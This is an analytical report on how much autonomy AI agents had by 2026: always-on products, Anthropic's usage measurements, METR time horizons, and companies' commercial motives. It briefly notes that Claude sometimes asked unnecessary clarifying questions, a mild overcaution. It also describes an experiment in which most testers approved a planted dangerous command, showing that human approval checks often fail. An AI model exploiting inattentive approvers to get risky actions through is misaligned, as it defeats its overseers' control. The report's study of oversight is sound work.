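ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a summary of a post by Theodor Dimache, adds Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot, Amazon Quick and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot to the list. It reports that all of them launched or changed significantly in 2026, but gives no plans, limits or default settings. This suggests that the other large companies are building the same kind of product, but doesn't show how many customers can use one.

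### What runs without being switched on

| Product | Kind of work | Who can get it | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Long and scheduled tasks | Developers, in public beta | The developer's program or schedule |
| Cowork scheduled tasks and Claude Code Routines | Scheduled tasks; Routines also respond to events | Users of those products | The user sets up each task |
| Codex | Tasks lasting hours | Codex users; persistent mode apparently unreleased | The user gives it a task |
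| ChatGPT dots | Always-on | Adults on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | A request, an ongoing assignment or the dot's own background search |
| Meta Muse | Always-on | Free in some countries | The user can give it things to watch |
| Claude Duet | Always-on | US Pro and Max subscribers from a waiting list | A message, or its own daily briefing |
| NanoClaw | Always-on | Anyone who can install it | A message or a schedule |

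Scheduled tasks are opt-in because they don't run until someone chooses a time and a job. Long tasks in Codex are also opt-in, since they start with a user's request.

Dots come closest to being on by default. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that they are "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", and Plus subscribers get one as part of their plan. A dot looks for ways to help without being asked, but only in apps the user has connected. Enterprise employees can have a dot but may not use it. Enterprise customers pay nothing extra for dots until January 13, 2027, according to the Japanese news site Labomaru, so some may turn them off when charges begin.

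ChatGPT's Free and Go plans don't include dots, while Plus subscribers are getting them gradually and can pause them (Thesis9, *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?*, 2026). At the September launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a product for billions of people "someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). ChatGPT's saved memories went from a small test to free accounts in seven months. To spread as fast, dots would have to reach free users by the end of April 2027, but a dot that works around the clock costs far more to run than saved memories do.

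## How much independence do people give agents in practice?

Codex can work for hours and a dot can run all day, but these limits don't show how long people let an agent work. The companies that run the agents have records of this, and Anthropic published the most detailed public figures in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions, where Anthropic can follow a job from start to finish. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies run on Claude through its public API, the interface that lets outside software use the model. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably group them into sessions. For example, it may not be able to tell whether a call that reads an invoice and another that drafts a payment belong to the same job.

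### How long Claude Code works before it stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and over the previous few months it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A programmer who makes 50 requests a day would see a turn that long about once a month.

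The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause. Heavy users may also have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious work, while the product improved.

After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic guesses that newcomers changed the mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Both changes could have lowered the figure without anyone becoming warier of agents.

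Turn length is a rough measure of independence. Faster models and sub-agents working in parallel finish the same job sooner, so turns could get shorter even as people delegate more.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They work for the company that makes the tool, so they are probably ahead of most customers in how they use it.

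### Why experienced users both approve and interrupt more

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user chose otherwise. People with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

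These two trends are compatible. In the first week, our bookkeeper checks every payment before the invoice assistant drafts it, and can refuse one to the wrong supplier without interrupting the assistant. Six months later, the bookkeeper lets the assistant work through the invoices and watches the drafts as they appear, and has to interrupt when one names the wrong supplier.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. The Decoder stressed that these users give the agent much more freedom without stepping in much more often. Even at a 9% interruption rate, most turns go uninterrupted, and we can't tell how many of those anyone was watching. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correction however closely they watch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).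 Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The approval figures are also limited to people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Claude limits its own independence too. It stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

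### Agents that other companies run on Claude

In the sample of API tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. When Anthropic checked its method, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no person, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. For example, a call might contain a message from a member of the public that the agent was only moderating. But a customer's staff may also review the finished work somewhere Anthropic can't see.

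People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so an agent that edits the same file 200 times counts far more than one that sends a single reminder. This means we can't conclude that 73% of agents have a supervisor. The sample also covers only one company's models and includes some security tests that looked like real work.

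### What had changed by autumn

The February figures date from when manual approval was the default. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode. In this mode, an automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. It said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

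Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also gives newer figures on what people allow:

- Users approved 97% of requests for permission, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking.
- A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

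The last figure measures a particular setting at the start of a session, so it isn't a continuation of the 20% and 40% figures from February.

A 97% approval rate could mean that almost all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them. To find out which, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

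The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The stakes were equally low throughout, so they can't explain the drop, which was probably due to fatigue or habit.

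This makes the February figures harder to interpret. A session where the user approves every step by hand may involve little more real oversight than one with automatic approval. That user is an approver (L4) by design but may be closer to an observer (L5) in practice, as Feng and colleagues feared.

OpenAI's data also suggests that people are delegating more work to agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves little time to approve each agent's steps. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though that share may have been very low to begin with.

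At OpenAI, 98% of employees use Codex agents, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*), who notes that all these figures come from OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found lower and more uneven adoption elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a more recent figure for how long turns last.

### What products allow

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded the features of 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025. They relied on public information and corrections from the companies, and did not test how the agents behaved. They rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes the user's role, from operator (L1) to observer (L5).

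| Type of product | Products | Usual autonomy | When a person has to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | Coding agents in this group asked before editing files or running commands. |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | Most asked only before risky steps such as logins and payments. |
| Business platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while the customer designs the agent, often L3 to L5 once it is running | The customer sets the rules. |

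The entry for coding agents is out of date for Claude Code, because auto mode is now the default on most plans.

Browser agents gave users the least control during a task. Once users had sent a request to Perplexity's Comet, for example, they had no easy way to steer it until it finished. On business platforms, people make most of their decisions in advance. If our firm built the invoice assistant on one, the bookkeeper might first choose its triggers and limits. Each new email could then start the assistant, with nobody involved in the task.

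Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) worked autonomously but documented no way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once, so a firm with a malfunctioning invoice assistant would have to shut down its customer-service agent too. A product may have a stop button that the Index doesn't list, but customers may not find it when they need it quickly.

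The companies disclosed much less about safety. The Index covers eight safety items for each product, or 240 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Information was missing more often for business platforms (66% of items) and browser agents (60%), the more autonomous types of product, than for chat assistants (44%). They found no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 products and nothing about outside testing for 23. They asked every company for corrections but received substantive comments on only four products.

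### Why many business agents stop after a few steps

Many companies that build their own agents give them much less independence. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

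Of the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. The invoice assistant's first job took about forty model calls, which would exceed the limit for most of these systems. By contrast, a single Codex turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The teams set these limits on purpose because they found the agents' plans unpredictable and put reliability first. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had the agent follow a sequence of tasks that people had fixed in advance. One such agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can only write a report for an engineer to act on. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where automated tests checked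 the results.

Part of the difference from coding agents is how soon people find mistakes. A programmer can run the tests and know within minutes whether the code works, while the insurance team learns about a mistake through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's treatment.

An agent limited to ten steps can still run without anyone watching. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests in overnight batches. At our firm, an assistant could match invoices overnight and leave the drafts for the bookkeeper to approve in the morning.

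Pan and colleagues' survey also gives a rough idea of how many agents get past the trial stage. McKinsey's figure of 62% includes organisations that were only experimenting. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 86 of 306 responses (28%) explicitly described an agent in production or in a pilot. The survey figure doesn't separate the two, but of the 20 agents in the interviews, 14 were in production and 6 were pilots. Most survey respondents came through agent-building events, a course and professional networks, so the 28% can't be applied to businesses in general.

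Pan and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. Their data is also over a year old, and teams with newer models may now allow more steps. But some of these limits will probably last, because a better model doesn't speed up an insurer's decision.

### METR's time horizon

People often compare these habits with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

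According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

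where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour one. Somebody who needs the work to be right four times out of five should therefore plan around 10 hours.

GPT-5's horizon, the length of task it had a 50% chance of completing, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That chance is an average, and GPT-5's success rate varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

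The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were still hard enough to test the model. METR added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the latest value is about one human work week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

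The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method it used to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. But a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error is possible because METR's new tasks mostly rely on estimated human times.

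Multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

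### Why the horizon can't be compared with run time

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a horizon of one work week doesn't mean that an agent runs for a week. In February, Anthropic contrasted Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon with the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code, 42 minutes, but warned that the two weren't directly comparable. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a five-hour task takes it about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe tasks of the same size.

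A long run can also consist of short tasks. Checking 3,000 invoices for double payments might take an agent six hours, but METR wouldn't count it as a long task if it could easily be divided among many people. Debugging a complicated system is closer to what METR means by a long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only if you know about the earlier ones.

METR's test conditions also differ from everyday work. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody interrupts the agent or answers its questions. The human completion times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it well.

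In real work, agents manage much shorter tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its agents could independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If success falls as tasks get longer, agents would succeed half the time at this work when tasks last roughly a few hours, well short of a week.

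The difference is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The results are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. Converting general benchmark scores into task lengths adds some error to those estimates, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, but these problems would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold difference.

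METR found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Is the gap closing?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This seems right for programming, though the comparison with METR's horizon is weak evidence for it. Staff interventions fell while success rose, which is better evidence.

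Products have moved fastest to close this gap. In early 2026, Claude Code users had to approve each step unless they opted out, and most sessions still involved manual approval. On the main individual plans, step-by-step approval is now off unless users turn it on. Many users had already loosened the rules themselves, so the new default partly follows what they were doing. The available evidence suggests that long unattended runs are not yet widely used. In the last published figures, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

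On well-defined software tasks, capability has probably grown faster than use. The horizon doubled roughly three times in about a year, from about five hours to a work week. The longest Claude Code turns doubled once and then became slightly shorter. The growth in day-long requests to Codex suggests that users may have caught up since.

In most other work, the limits that companies set on agents look more like a reasonable response to unreliability than a failure to use what the agents can do. If an agent completes four out of five tasks that take a person 15 minutes, someone still has to find the one that failed. Giving that agent a whole day's work would mainly create more mistakes to find.

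## Why do companies build these properties in?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all launched always-on agents in autumn 2026, although the last published figures showed that long unattended runs were rare. Companies build for the use they expect, and they expect to profit from these properties for several reasons. An agent can save a customer's staff time, give the customer a reason to stay, match a rival's product, and increase use of a metered service. It can also supply information for training and advertising.

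Anthropic gave its reasons in its S-1, the registration statement a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it deserves more trust than a product announcement, though its purpose is still to sell shares.

### Saved labour

In its S-1, Anthropic cites the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, objects that this is very different from the revenue available to companies that sell models. The figure also doesn't measure how much labour agents have saved. Anthropic calls the agents it hopes will do some of this work "Virtual Collaborators" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

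Outsiders also see a commercial motive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book warning about superintelligent AI, argues that developers make their systems agentic because it makes business sense. The essayist Gwern made a broader economic argument for agents years earlier.

A customer would want an agent to work with little supervision because supervising it takes employees' time. Suppose an employee takes six hours to reconcile a month of accounts, at a cost of $240, and an agent can attempt the job for $10. Having somebody check the finished accounts takes 45 minutes, while having them approve each step takes three hours. Approving each step does catch more mistakes early, so fewer jobs have to be redone by hand.

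| | Check only the result | Approve each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $10 | $10 |
| Employee's checking time | $30 | $120 |
| Expected cost of redoing the job | 20% × $240 = $48 | 5% × $240 = $12 |
| Expected total | $88 | $142 |

Approving each step and checking only the result are both cheaper than paying the employee to do the whole job, but checking only the result saves a further $54. Most of the remaining cost is the employee's time, so cutting the agent's price by 40%, from $10 to $6, would save only $4 per job. Even with a rather unreliable agent, checking only the result stays cheaper until the company has to redo 42.5% of the jobs.

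The table leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. If one job in a hundred contains a mistake that step-by-step approval would have caught but the final check misses, an average cost of $5,400 per mistake would cancel the $54 saving. A payment to the wrong account could easily cost that much. However, step-by-step approval may catch fewer mistakes than the table assumes, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a dangerous command.

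Long-running autonomy saves the most labour, because every interruption uses an employee's time. Persistent memory and self-editing also save labour. If notes about the company's accounts cut the share of jobs that have to be redone from 20% to 15%, they would save $12 per job, which is more than the agent costs.

There is little evidence outside programming that customers save this much. According to Rijo, Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, which would buy at most seven jobs at $10 each. Anthropic reports that Cowork, its agent for office work, spread faster than Claude Code had at the same point after release, but that measures adoption, not hours saved.

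Lorica also doubts that other office workers will follow programmers in adopting agents. When software gets cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, so demand for coding agents can keep growing. An insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims, so it can still save money on staff but will run out of work for the agent much sooner.

### Cheaper long tasks

Until recently, long tasks could cost more to run than they saved in labour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5 on typical workloads and 78% less per solved task on one benchmark of long coding tasks. With those reductions, an ordinary task that used to cost $10 would now cost $6, and a long one that used to cost $50 would cost $11. The long task would go from five times the cost of the ordinary one to less than twice.

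The cost per solved task includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20 and 40% succeed, a solved task costs $50. If each attempt costs $8.80 and 80% succeed, a solved task costs $11. A model can therefore lower the cost of long work by using fewer tokens, failing less often, or both. Failures matter more in long tasks because an agent may work for hours before it fails.

The 78% figure comes from a single benchmark and was reported by the company that sells the model, so customers may save less on their own work. Some saving is plausible, though, and Anthropic says always-on agents have become practical partly because long tasks are cheaper and partly because agents are better at judging what users want and when to check with them.

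### Keeping customers

A user who has spent a year correcting an assistant may not want to start again with another. Android Authority argued in March 2026 that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory of them and their chat history, and that this helped ChatGPT because it came first. Google seems to agree, as Sanglaji (2026), a manager of the Gemini app, acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting".

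Anthropic and Google both tried to remove this obstacle in March 2026. On March 2, Anthropic gave free users memory and made it easier to import memories from other chatbots. The import tool is just a prompt (Willison, 2026). The user pastes it into the old assistant, which lists the instructions, personal details, projects and preferences it has stored, word for word where possible. The user then copies the list into Claude, which might need up to 24 hours to incorporate it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

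Google's tool followed on March 26. It works similarly but can also import a ZIP file of the user's whole chat history. Users can then search those conversations in Gemini and continue them. At launch, the tool excluded business accounts, under-18s and everyone in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

These tools would have made leaving ChatGPT quite easy for people who stayed mainly because of the facts it had stored. A few minutes of copying would transfer the nut allergy and the preference for short answers, but not connected apps, scheduled tasks or a dot's half-finished search for a flat. The copied list may also be incomplete, since it depends on what the old assistant includes. Neither company appears to have published how many people used the tools, so we don't know how much difference they made.

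The import tools mainly help companies that are trying to win users from competitors. SiliconANGLE noted that ChatGPT had no equivalent on March 2, as one would expect from the market leader. Easier switching can also make memory more necessary for a challenger, because new users can bring a year's worth of preferences only to an assistant that can store them.

Bloomberg also described Anthropic's decision to offer a free memory feature as an attempt to retain new consumers after several days of "unprecedented demand". That is a journalist's interpretation, but the timing is consistent with it.

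PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code locks in business customers by becoming part of their systems for testing and releasing software and for complying with rules, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value in six to twelve months and switching costs to last longer.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that it doesn't rely on customers being unable to leave. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has therefore offered discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. It would have less reason to offer these discounts if it were sure its customers couldn't leave. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than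 its second-quarter revenue.

The four properties probably account for only a small part of business lock-in. Several companies' agents can read the same AGENTS.md file, so a customer can take its written rules elsewhere. An agent's permissions, schedules and software connections take more work to move. Persistent memory is therefore more useful for retaining consumers, and long-running agents are more useful for retaining businesses once those agents are deeply connected to other systems.

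### Matching rivals

Anthropic brought memory to free users about a year and a half after ChatGPT did. This is the clearest case of one company matching another, because Anthropic had previously limited memory to paying customers and had much to gain from ChatGPT users who were trying Claude.

Companies also copied the way their rivals sold memory. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how their marketing changed over about four months in 2025. Meta promised a highly personalised assistant in January, and Google promised "no more starting over from scratch" in February. On April 4, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote that Copilot remembered "who you are". On April 10, OpenAI announced its broader ChatGPT memory, and by the end of the month Meta was advertising an app "built to get to know you".

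Companies that launch similar products close together aren't always copying one another. Muse, dots and Duet came out within about six weeks, but each must have taken longer than that to build. The companies may have expected one another's products, or their models may have become cheap and reliable enough for such products at about the same time. Google's import tool came out 24 days after Anthropic's, but SiliconANGLE had already reported that Google was working on it.

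Competition also encourages the deepest kind of self-editing, in which a model works on its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", or have AI do the work of improving AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Pressure from rivals can therefore make a property hard for a developer to do without, even if customers have no need to ask for it and most would never see it.

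### More paid usage per customer

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot ten questions a day and each uses 2,000 tokens, or 20,000 in all. An agent that makes 40 model calls to finish one job, with an average prompt of 25,000 tokens, uses a million, which is 50 times as many before any discount for repeated text.

Whether this is good for the seller depends on how it charges. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes Anthropic's old business plan as a fixed monthly fee of $40 or $200 per user. This worked only while most people used a small fraction of what they paid for, which stopped being true with agents. If an agent on the $40 plan ran every night and cost Anthropic $60 a month to serve, the company would lose $20 a month on that user.

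Under the new plan, access costs $10 a month for nontechnical users and $20 for technical ones, and the customer pays separately for tokens. The same nightly agent now brings in more money the more tokens it uses. According to Kahn, businesses that pay by use accounted for about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, customers are using more agents for more steps, which raises the number of tokens per task and therefore Anthropic's revenue. One Morningstar analyst calls this revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

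Usage pricing gives companies a reason to build in long-running autonomy and, to a lesser extent, persistent memory, since customers pay for stored notes each time they go into a prompt. Flat subscriptions have the opposite effect. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 some users found that Claude Code had disappeared from the $20 Pro plan. Anthropic called it a small test. The cost of heavy users may have been the reason, and it could also explain why OpenAI started dots on a $100 plan.

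A seller can't simply make its agents use more tokens, because customers notice the bill. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, who calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of the cost.

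The lower cost of long tasks eases this conflict but reduces the seller's revenue per task. If customers pay 78% less per solved task, they have to buy about 4.5 times as many for revenue to stay the same (1 / 0.22 ≈ 4.5). If they pay 40% less, they have to buy about 1.7 times as many. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to find more long tasks for its agents to do.

### Data for training

Developers can also learn from watching agents work. Cursor, for example, turned users' reactions into training signals several times a day, and data from its editor later helped train Grok 4.5. An agent that finishes a whole programming task produces a record of what it tried and whether the tests passed, which is more useful for training than a chat that ends without feedback.

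The value of user data gives developers a reason to want long-running autonomy and to retrain their models on what users do. It gives them less reason to offer persistent memory, because a company whose terms allow it to train on conversations can do so whether or not the assistant remembers them. Memory may still increase the data indirectly if people share more with an assistant that remembers them. Gaertner argues that an assistant helps users and captures their data in the same exchange, and that better help leaves more to capture.

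Cursor has described its method in detail, but for other companies this motive is mostly inferred. Lorica advises companies in general to worry less about defending any particular model and more about what they learn from using it. That is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't show that a developer added a property to collect it.

### Advertising based on what is remembered

OpenAI shows ads to ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans. It said that in its first tests it chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Someone who asks about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. With memory, the system could also use a conversation from last month in which the user mentioned cooking for a family of five.

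According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to select ads if both memory and ad personalisation are on. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* found that the option to use past conversations was greyed out on an account with memory disabled. A user who turns memory off is therefore harder to target, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to leave memory on by default.

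The rules may differ between places or may have changed over time. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, August 2026) describes a version in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before ads draw on their activity. Until a user agrees, OpenAI selects ads by the current topic, general location and type of device. In each version, OpenAI promises that advertisers can't see chats or memories and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

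ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so even a small gain per user from better ad targeting could bring in a large income. That income could help pay for memory on free accounts.

Advertising seems to be an extra reason for OpenAI to keep memory on and make it more detailed, but it doesn't explain why companies began to offer memory. ChatGPT's free users had saved memories long before the product carried ads. OpenAI has also given its newest memory designs first to Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no ads. Anthropic also turned memory on by default for personal accounts, though it has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

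So far it has given companies little reason to build in the other properties. OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after they click an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A shop's sponsored agent could be useful without working overnight or editing its own instructions.

### Why strict continual learning has gained less

The same incentives might seem to favour models whose weights change with use. Such a model could make fewer mistakes, and users would find it much harder to take what it had learned to a competitor. A user can copy a list of preferences from ChatGPT into Claude, but changes to one company's model weights would be no use in another's. If keeping users were the strongest motive, developers would probably push hard for this kind of learning.

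Most of the other incentives are weaker here because text already provides much of the benefit. A line in a file can stop the invoice assistant from paying a credit note, and a written profile is enough to select an ad. Changing the weights would add less, and that gain would have to outweigh forgetting, the loss of a fixed version to test, and the cost of keeping separate weights for each user.

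Customers also replace their models quickly. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Suppose a company spends two months teaching a model its procedures through weight updates, and a better model comes out four months later. The better the new model is, the less the company will want to keep the one it trained. It can give its notes to the new model on the first day, but it has to repeat the training.

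Metered pricing may further weaken the developer's incentive to train frequently used text into the weights, because doing so would shorten the prompts that customers pay for. This is unlikely to be decisive, since the developer could charge for the training instead.

There is also little competitive pressure yet, since none of the leading developers seems to have such a product for the others to match. That could change quickly if one of them released a model that learned a customer's work noticeably better than notes allow.

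### How much of the demand comes from suppliers?

These explanations all depend on customers wanting what the properties offer. Suppliers also have strong reasons to create that demand. Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, Kahn reports, and it owes much of that money even if its customers use little of the computing. The total commitment is about ten times what the company would earn in a year at its second-quarter rate. In its S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Agents that run for hours are an obvious way to use the computing.

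Marketing has also expanded the need that memory is supposed to meet. Gaertner points out that when OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it offered to save people from repeating information. In April 2025, Altman looked forward to systems that "get to know you over your life". Few people had expressed a need for that, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* notes that some users don't want a chatbot with persistent memory.

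Defaults make such doubts hard to see in usage numbers. An employee whose company has ChatGPT Enterprise may have a dot without having asked for one. In September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Claude's chat app with Cowork, so that users can go from a simple question to a multi-step task in the same conversation. This will probably increase the number of people who use an agent, including some who only meant to ask a question.

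Part of the demand, however, started with users. Gaertner describes a newsletter for busy women in midlife that explained how to set up ChatGPT's memory for readers tired of re-explaining their lives. No AI company wrote that advice. Gaertner criticizes how companies sell memory, but accepts that a mother of two who runs a business is relieved not to have to repeat herself.

Revenue from metered usage is harder to attribute to hype. Anthropic's total revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from businesses that could have cut their spending at short notice. A company may try an agent because its competitors are talking about agents, but it is less likely to let the bill grow every month if it gets nothing back. By April 2026, more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, according to Morningstar.

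These totals don't show which properties customers were paying for. Customers may have spent much of the money on short coding sessions with a programmer present. The case that suppliers are driving demand is therefore stronger for always-on assistants, which are new and often bundled into a larger plan. Once Enterprise customers have to pay extra for dots, the number who keep them will be much better evidence of demand than the number who have one now.

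## What goes wrong, and have companies pulled back?

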